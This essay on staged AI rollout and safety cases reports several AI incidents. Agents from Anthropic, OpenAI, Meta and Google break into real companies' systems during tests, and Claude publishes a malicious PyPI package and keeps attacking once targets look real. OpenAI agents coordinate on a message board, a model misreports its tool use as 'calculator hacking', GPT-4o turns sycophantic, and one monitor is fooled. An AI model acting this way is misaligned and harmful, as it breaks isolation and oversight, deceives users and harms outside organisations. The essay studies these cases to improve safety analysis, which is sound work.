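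### Making an assumption measurable

A safety case may assume that a person reviews every consequential action. If a coding agent asks its user for permission before it deletes files or sends data to another machine, the software can record when each request appeared and when the user approved it. People read about four words a second, so a user who approves within two seconds has probably not read much of the request. The share of approvals given within two seconds is therefore a usable indicator of whether the assumption holds.

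The developer should also choose a threshold and a response before the stage begins. Some quick approvals are reasonable because the user recognises a familiar command, so the threshold might be 5%. The response might be to stop counting human review as a safeguard and withdraw the permissions that depended on it until the developer has fixed the problem.

Suppose the safety case is based on reviewers stopping 90% of dangerous actions, but 30% of approvals turn out to take less than two seconds. If reviews that quick stop no dangerous actions, reviewers stop at most 63% overall, and dangerous actions get through almost four times as often as expected. A hundred users might give a thousand approvals in a day, which is enough to measure the 30% to within about three percentage points.

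A low share of quick approvals would not prove that people review the actions properly. A user may leave a request on the screen while doing something else and then approve it unread. Users who know about the two-second limit may wait three seconds. The developer could add a seeded test that shows users a harmless request that looks dangerous, and count how many approve it.

### Safety performance indicators and dynamic safety cases

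UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, includes measurements of this kind, called safety performance indicators. Each one links a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or needs review, even if no accident has happened. Bishop and colleagues note that the standard adopts the approach Koopman favours, in which makers keep updating the safety case.

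Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, such as how often a human driver has to take over. They see relating the leading indicators to actual safety as a major difficulty. This matters less for testing a premise. A developer can see that people aren't reviewing the agent's actions even if it can't predict how many accidents will follow. It would need that prediction to calculate how much the risk has risen.

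Proposals for dynamic safety cases extend this approach by connecting the whole argument to incoming data. For example, if users approve too many requests within two seconds of seeing them, the system marks the claim about human review as doubtful, along with every conclusion that depends on it. This would suit AI well because developers change their systems often. But whoever maintains the argument can raise a threshold after the data have crossed it, so the strictness of a dynamic safety case depends on the rules for changing it.

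### Systems that were supposed to be isolated

Several incidents in 2026 show how long a false assumption can last. The assumption was that an agent could not reach the internet. The incidents happened in tests before release, but many safety cases for agents also depend on this assumption.

Anthropic tests how well its models can break into computers by giving them a fictional target and a piece of hidden information to find. It runs these tests without the filters that protect its public models, and considers this safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but some machines in environments built by the testing company Irregular were connected.

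Neither company knew this until July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its earlier evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

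In four of the runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

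Anthropic's search also relied on a wrong assumption about which runs could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for outside investigators, the company found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

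Irregular tested models for other companies too. CTV News reported that Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Willison quotes a press report that Google confirmed a similar case, in which Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran.

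Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that these cases drew attention to Irregular, which several leading developers trusted to test their models. Because the developers shared a tester, one mistake could undermine several safety cases at once. If a second developer's tests had found no problems, that would have added little reassurance, because those tests could have had the same hidden fault.

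Irregular's and Anthropic's explanations partly differ. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it found first. Irregular also says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. If both had been required to approve a written list of assumptions, they might have discovered the misunderstanding before the first test. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

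Irregular had checked the fictional company's name when it designed the scenario, but missed the little-known real website. Even a correct check could have become out of date, because anyone can register a new web address. Irregular therefore recommends rechecking each scenario before every run.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the machines at Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agent got online through a previously unknown vulnerability. A check before OpenAI's test might have found no open connection, and the agent would still have broken the assumption that it had no internet access. The developer of a capable agent therefore has to keep checking while it runs.

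### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A developer can test some assumptions before it gives anyone access to a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove one of its replies and have the new model write one instead. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or helping with violent crime. The researchers use the frequency of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release.

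OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the company had removed identifying information. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

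Some errors were much larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

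When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more useful for behaviours whose rates did change, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about.

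The method can also find unexpected behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. They did this analysis after the release, so it doesn't show that the method prevented anything. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in that traffic. This one success gives little information about how often the method would find rarer behaviour.

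Replays also help with the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. A model is therefore less likely in a replay than in a conventional test to behave well just because it recognises that it is being tested.

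### How much live use can simulation replace?

A developer that can find a common fault by replaying old conversations has no good reason to let users find it first, but replay can miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the bias this introduces. They add that this would not be enough if a new feature creates a danger that old conversations do not trigger.

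The main study leaves out some important users. It excluded business accounts, the interface for other companies' programs, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats that ChatGPT does not save, and people who refused to let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a serious crime would presumably prefer to be in one of these groups.

A replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how real users adapt to a new model by giving it harder tasks, trusting it more or rewording requests it has refused. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but a one-reply replay can still miss attackers who base each attempt on the model's earlier answers.

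An agent using tools may make hundreds of requests to other programs, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, giving the second model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That this access is read-only is itself an assumption, and after the incidents at Irregular a developer should check it before every run.

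*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a similar experience at Nubank, a digital bank that screens its customer-service agents with simulated conversations. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening caught failed tool requests and a faulty server configuration. But in the simulation, tools that could change customers' records returned invented responses, so it could not show what the agent's actions would do to real accounts. Nubank still evaluates its agents with real customers before deciding whether to deploy them.

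Outsiders can use the method too, although less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An outside group could check a developer's claims about common behaviour without seeing private conversations, but it could learn much less about people who use new tools.

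### Why a single observation can be enough

Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If all the runs had been alike, a series of 1,000 tests would have had only a 4% chance of including an intrusion. But trying to load a public web page from one of the connected machines would have shown within seconds that the premise was false. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

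The same difference applies to catastrophes. In the earlier example, a 1% doubt about the safety case gave a risk bound of about 1 in 100,000 per use. Suppose the safety case depends on isolation. If the developer finds an open connection, the case no longer supports the low figure, and the bound rises a hundredfold to the worst rate, 1 in 1,000. If the developer checks and finds no connection, and doubt about isolation made up a third of the total doubt, the bound falls only to about 1 in 150,000.

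Staged rollout can contribute most to controlling tail risk by showing the developer that its low risk estimate was unjustified before a catastrophe does. The developer can then close the connection, withdraw a permission or write a new argument.

Staff could have checked the connection without a rollout, and a developer should check everything it can in advance. Real use is most valuable for testing premises about how people behave. Reviewers get bored after hundreds of requests, and customers share accounts or connect an agent to tools its developer never considered. An afternoon test with a few paid participants would probably miss much of this.

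A false premise also doesn't always mean the system is dangerous. If the quick approvals were all for harmless commands, and another safeguard blocks the dangerous ones, the risk may hardly change. A developer that has to stop for every minor discrepancy will soon be tempted to loosen its thresholds, so it should choose indicators for the few premises that would invalidate its risk estimate if they were false.

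### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Indicators cover only the assumptions on the list. For example, a limit on the length of each run would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another on a software server. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that methods for anticipating misuse of advanced AI are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Some assumptions also matter only when very many people or agents use a system at once.

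Anthropic's incidents exposed an assumption of this kind about the models themselves. Its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. In July, the company said its models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims on the models' written reasoning. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

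The research model that had stopped by itself may have done so by luck. When Anthropic restarted that run from various points, the model usually continued its attack. So the company could not rely on a model to stop once the model had good evidence that its targets were real.

One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat its actions as having no real consequences. The monitor worked only if the model described its situation accurately. Other monitors that Anthropic had built to block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

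Developers can look for missing assumptions by reading random transcripts without a particular fault in mind, or by studying what went wrong elsewhere, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither method finds everything. When Williams and colleagues reviewed about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, they could expect to find only kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations. Even this limit assumed that the review would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

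A developer can also record how many assumptions it adds to the safety case during each stage. If it adds three or four at every stage, the list is probably still incomplete. Adding none is encouraging only if somebody was looking for missing assumptions.

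## Can near misses and smaller failures stand in for the catastrophe?

A catastrophe usually takes several steps. An AI agent that shut down a power grid would first have to leave the environment it was supposed to work in, then get into the grid operator's systems, and then go on long enough to do damage. A precursor is a lesser event that completes some of these steps. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so a developer can count them and hope to calculate the rest:

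P(catastrophe) = P(precursor) × P(catastrophe given the precursor)

Suppose agents escape from their environment 50 times in a million runs, and no catastrophe follows. The developer then knows the escape rate to within about 30%. It knows very little about the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, because 50 harmless escapes rule out only values above about 6%. The chance might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. To narrow it down, the developer needs a causal model of what else would have to go wrong after an escape and how likely each step is.

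The formula also covers only catastrophes that pass through the precursor. A count of escaped agents, for example, does not include a person who gets help with a pathogen in an ordinary conversation. A full calculation needs a term for each other route, including routes nobody has thought of.

### How the American nuclear regulator scores near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked this way for more than 40 years. It set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). In its calculations, the NRC treats damage to a reactor's core as the catastrophe.

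Power companies must report certain faults to the NRC. Analysts screen the reports and study the serious ones with a computer model of the plant, which contains the possible sequences of failures and a probability for each part. They change the model to match what happened, for example by marking a pump as failed, and calculate how likely core damage was under those conditions. If an event disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was out of order for a while, the result is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage during that time.

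According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if it carries a risk of at least 1 in a million, as an important precursor from 1 in 10,000 and as a significant one from 1 in 1,000. A routine emergency shutdown in which all the safety equipment works doesn't count. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 165 event reports for 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors.

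The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) lists significant near misses at nuclear plants. In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba plant short-circuited during a storm and cut off one reactor's outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker that should have connected one of them failed to close, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to close it. The core was not damaged, but the NRC put the chance of damage at 2 in 1,000. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant came much closer to damaging the core, which workers saved with improvised repairs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

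Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and it turns out that it had not worked since the previous test. During that month, the other generator was out of service for five days of planned maintenance. Either report alone would seem fairly minor, but together they show that the plant went those five days with no working emergency generator, without anyone knowing.

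This gives each event a weight, which is much more useful than a count. In an earlier report, the NRC counted 138 precursors in a decade. If each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, they would add up to 0.0014 expected accidents. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant turned out to have a damaged reactor lid and possible faults in its emergency cooling, which the NRC scored at 6 in 1,000, about four times that total.

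### What a model of an AI catastrophe would need

The NRC's method works because engineers know which barriers keep a fault from damaging the core. They repeatedly test the same kinds of pumps and valves at many plants, so they know how often each kind fails. The plants also change slowly, so a failure rate measured last year still applies.

Even so, the method has gaps. The NRC didn't finish adding earthquakes to its plant models until December 2017, and companies usually don't have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several.

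AI developers are in a much worse position. Several barriers might stop an agent after it escapes: its own restraint, its lack of skill, staff who read an alert, or the defences of whatever it attacks. Nobody has a complete list of such barriers or a tested failure rate for most of them, and the model may change within months.

Suppose three barriers remain after an escape, and we know only that each fails between 1% and 50% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 8. That range includes all three of the NRC's thresholds, so we can't use the calculation to distinguish a trivial precursor from a serious one.

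I don't think this makes the exercise pointless.

Developers can use seeded tests to estimate the failure rate of at least one barrier, the monitoring. Writing down the model also forces a developer to identify what would have stopped an event from getting worse, and to notice when it was only luck. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after staff had seen warnings. By then, the isolation of the test network, OpenAI's own response and Hugging Face's outer defences had all failed. Clearly, little tested protection remained, though nobody can reliably estimate the chance that what was left would have prevented something worse.

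### Heinrich's triangle

People who have no causal model often rely on a ratio. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Later writers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the large ones in proportion.

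Using near misses and smaller failures to stand in for the catastrophe is reasonable when luck alone decides how bad an accident is. A falling hammer may hit the floor, a foot or a head, and a net that catches it prevents all three. The method fails when minor and severe accidents have different causes. In March 2005, an overfilled tower at BP's Texas City refinery released flammable liquid, and the explosion killed 15 people. Preventing slips and cuts does not prevent such a release, but the review panel led by James Baker found in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

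American national figures also fit the triangle badly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded non-fatal injuries in private industry fell by more than a third between 2006 and 2019, while the rate of deaths at work fell by only about a sixth. Employers may have become less willing to record minor injuries, which would explain part of the difference but would also make recorded injuries an even worse guide to deaths.

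Halving the amount of spam a model writes does not halve the risk of an epidemic. But a small failure does matter if the same fault could also allow a severe one. For example, a simple rewording might get a model to write spam that it normally refuses to write. If the same training is supposed to stop the model from explaining how to make a toxin, the spam has exposed a weakness in the protection against both.

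### Extrapolating from prompts that almost worked

AI developers have an advantage over nuclear engineers at one step in the chain, because they can rerun the model as often as they like. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, that answer is a near miss whose probability they can measure. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, described earlier, uses such probabilities.

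A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From each sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers took the ten most likely to produce a harmful answer, fitted a straight line to their probabilities on a transformed scale, and extended it to between 10,000 and 90,000 prompts. The longest extrapolation covers almost three orders of magnitude.

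Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt came within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. Most of the errors were on the safe side, since the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The method needs a sample that resembles future prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest taking it from past use or a small trial release, and an early rollout stage could provide that. They did not test what happens when the users change, and the next stage of a rollout usually brings in different users.

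Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Forecasts made from samples of only 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

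For a very similar score on one small model, the forecasts were too low on average when based on 1,000 prompts and too high when based on 25,000. Because the error changed direction as the sample grew, a developer can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

The worst errors arise when the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and attacked it with various prompts, of which 0.32% were specially optimised. A sample of 44 usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. When they drew the sample only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Curve fitting cannot correct this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

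They propose training models to make the forecasts accurate, and this worked well in several experiments. In their first attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved and the measured risk fell enormously, but the models had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A precursor that a developer trains against can disappear without the system becoming any better, much as BP's injury rate improved before the explosion.

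*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. The researchers build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers and correct for how much less likely the original model was to write them. About 500 samples are then enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method estimates the chance of any harmful answer, while Jones and colleagues mostly used the chance of one particular sentence.

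Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but 19% of the time when the question was reworded in one particular way. Their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but they had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions between the prompts used to make the forecasts and those used to test them, so practically every question appeared in both sets. The random split ensured that the test met the method's main assumption, but prompts from a new group of users won't meet it.

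### The 80 incidents in California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks on other organisations. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. In the statement NPR quotes, he neither confirms nor disputes the number, and no court has tested the claim.

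If the allegation is true, there were at least 80 such events, easily enough to refute a safety case that treated them as isolated accidents. California thinks there may have been more. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the attacks.

The number is much less useful as a rate, because the coverage doesn't give the total number of runs and it is unclear what counts as an incident. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office describing the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which may not mean 80 losses of control. An agent that posts its work on a public website against instructions is out of control but hasn't attacked anybody. Definitions can also change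 which system looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the ratios between models' failure rates varied with how broadly it defined failure.

The count also can't show whether incidents are becoming more frequent, because OpenAI began searching its old logs intensively after July. Suppose there were 100 incidents in one half-year and 50 in the next, and the company found 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Its count would double from 20 to 40 while the true number halved. A developer that searched less would look safer because it would find fewer incidents. To measure a trend, a developer would have to define an incident in advance, record the number of runs and search both periods equally hard. The NRC has an easier task because regulations determine what plants must report.

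Eighty incidents without a catastrophe offer limited reassurance. Even if they were independent and alike, they would rule out only a chance of catastrophe above about 3.7% per incident. Many of them may also share a cause, in which case they amount to far fewer than 80 separate trials.

### How far should a precursor change the estimate?

A precursor should raise the estimate of catastrophe if it would have been surprising had the safety case been right. Suppose the prior doubt is 1%. If the safety case is wrong, there is a 60% chance of a certain precursor during the stage, and if it is right, the chance is 2%. The table gives the doubt that remains at the end:

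| Assumption | Staff detect the precursor | Staff detect nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice every precursor | 23% | 0.4% |
| Staff notice half of them | 23% | 0.7% |
| Staff notice half, and half of the dangerous faults give no extra warning | 14% | 0.9% |

In the last row, detecting a precursor multiplies the doubt by 14, while detecting none reduces it by only about a seventh. Poor monitoring makes the absence of detections weaker evidence, but it barely affects the evidence from a precursor that was detected. Because some faults give no warning, a longer stage can't reduce the doubt below a certain level.

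Seeing a precursor changes the estimated risk of catastrophe only slightly if the precursor is also common in safe systems. Any large AI service attracts spammers, so finding some is almost no evidence about the risk of an epidemic. Finding none would be more worrying, since it would suggest that the monitoring is broken.

By this standard, the Hugging Face intrusion should have considerably raised the estimated risk of catastrophes caused by agents, because it defeated isolation and human oversight, which most safety cases for dangerous agents rely on. It should have changed the estimate for an engineered epidemic much less. A developer can repair the fault that allowed the intrusion, but it should become more confident only to the extent that it has new evidence about the other barriers.

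## When does a quiet stage mislead?

A stage can stay quiet because its first users include no attackers, or because monitoring misses harmful use. A later model may also behave differently from the one used in that stage. But a quiet stage can mislead even if the users are representative, the monitoring works and the model stays the same. The harm may take longer to appear than the stage lasts, or appear only among far more users. The developer may be measuring the wrong thing, or may overlook a warning it has grown used to.

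### Harm that takes longer than the stage

RotaShield's extra cases occurred within three weeks of a dose, so doctors could link them to the vaccine. Someone who used a model's help to start an epidemic would need much longer, because they would still have to find materials and a place to work, learn practical skills and repeat whatever failed.

Suppose that this takes a year on average and that finishing times are exponential, meaning that the chance of finishing on any given day doesn't depend on how long the work has already taken. The share of eventually successful attempts that finish within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/365). About 8% of them finish during a 30-day stage if they all start on the first day, and about 4% if they start at random times during the stage. Even if five people start on the first day and would all eventually succeed, the stage has a 66% chance of ending without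 an epidemic.

The exponential assumption is generous to the developer, because it lets some people finish almost at once. Real preparation probably involves several steps that each take time. Four steps in a row, each taking three months on average, also add up to a year, but hardly anyone completes all four in the first month:

| Length of stage | Share finished, exponential | Share finished, four steps |
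|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | 0.04% |
| 90 days | 22% | 2% |
| One year | 63% | 57% |
| Two years | 86% | 96% |

A developer would have to wait three years for 95% of the exponential attempts to finish, far longer than most models stay in use. Meanwhile, access usually grows. If the number of users doubles every two months, it will be 64 times as large a year after the first attempt began. Withdrawing the model then would not erase what earlier users had learned from it.

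Developers can partly address this by looking for preparation instead of harm, because requests for help appear in the logs long before any harm occurs. Anthropic blocked the request about a mosquito-borne virus while the applicants were still writing their grant application. A developer can also keep its logs and search them again with better filters. Neither measure helps once the work has moved off the developer's computers. By the time Anthropic found the Yemeni cell, the cell had already built tools that no longer needed Claude.

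### Failures that need many copies or many users

London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed under the crowds. People on a swaying bridge adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further. The structure absorbs these pushes when few people are walking, but above a critical number of walkers the swaying grows. Crossings by small groups, however many, would not have revealed the problem.

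AI agents that can influence one another may have a similar threshold. Suppose one copy of an agent picks up a dangerous habit, such as a way round a security check, and each other copy has a 1 in 5,000 chance of learning it from any copy that has it. With 1,000 copies running, each copy with the habit passes it to 0.2 others on average, so the habit soon dies out after reaching an average of about 1.25 copies. With 10,000 copies running, each copy with the habit passes it to two others on average. The habit then has about an 80% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 8,000 copies.

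The smaller stage would look almost perfectly safe, and counting catastrophes would have given no warning. But a developer that measured how far each habit spread could have calculated that the threshold lay at about 5,000 copies, where each copy passes the habit on to one other. This calculation assumes that copies influence one another in the same way at every scale, and a new channel between them would make that assumption false. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had built a message board that about 1,200 of them used, and tests of a single agent could not have shown what they would do together.

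A failure can also depend on scale even if copies of a model never interact. Suppose 100 companies use AI to check their software for dangerous flaws, and each company's checker fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a 100-day stage will include about ten of them, scattered among the companies. If all the companies use one model and the same input makes it fail everywhere, all the checkers fail on the same day. Each company's average failure rate is the same, but the stage has a 90% chance of including no failures.

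So the more dangerous arrangement is more likely to produce a quiet stage. After a wider release, 10,000 companies would fail together, and none of them could lend staff or a working checker to the others.

A developer can run many copies together in a sealed environment before release, though simulated customers won't depend on the model as real ones do. It can also release updates to different groups on different days and make sure critical users can switch to something else. These measures limit how many users one fault reaches at once, but two models trained on similar data may still share the fault.

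### An update that users liked

OpenAI began sending an update of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model, besides flattering people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

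The update had passed several checks. OpenAI had run offline tests, using fixed sets of questions, on mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the update.

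None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

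A larger trial would not have helped, because adding users gives a more precise estimate of how many people prefer the model without showing whether it gives them bad advice. If 55% of 10,000 users prefer the new version, the standard error is about half a percentage point. With a million users, it falls to a twentieth of a point.

The trial was also a weak check because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well when the company judged it by approval. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy back. Testing each change separately would have missed an effect that appeared only when they were combined.

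Delay also played a part. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating records what someone thinks of an answer that day, so a person who makes a rash decision on the model's advice may rate the advice highly and regret the decision months later.

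The wider release did expose the fault within three days, because users could see it in their own conversations. OpenAI could then reverse the update.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. The promise matters more than the new tests, which check for a fault the company already knows about. It will also be harder to keep, because testers' misgivings are often mistaken. Suppose that 5% of updates are seriously flawed, and that testers object to 60% of these and to 20% of the others. An objection then raises the chance of a serious flaw to only 14%. That is still easily high enough to justify a week's delay to find out what the testers noticed.

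### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The company Morton Thiokol built the Space Shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber rings, called O-rings. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, traced how both organisations responded when it did:

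| Date | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | The review before the next flight did not consider it |
| March 1984 | Analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches; a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed in a test | They called the erosion acceptable |
| January 1985 | Four joints had problems on the coldest flight so far | They called it an acceptable risk |
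| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches, against a revised maximum of 0.070 | They banned further launches until someone resolved the problem, then waived the ban six times in a row |

Much of the argument for each decision was that earlier flights had come back. The tracking system for flight reviews kept only anomalies that went beyond previous experience, so as O-ring damage became more common, the system was less likely to keep it. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in another tracking system, although engineers had not fixed it. A Thiokol engineer told the commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

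Challenger took off five days later, in colder weather than any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches.

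The Shuttle's 24 earlier flights could hardly settle the disagreement. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return, and if the managers were right, it was nearly 100%. The condition of the rings was much better evidence, because seven of the 24 flights had come back with signs of heat damage or leaking gas. Feynman objected to managers who saw a "safety factor of three" in a ring eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. He pointed out that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

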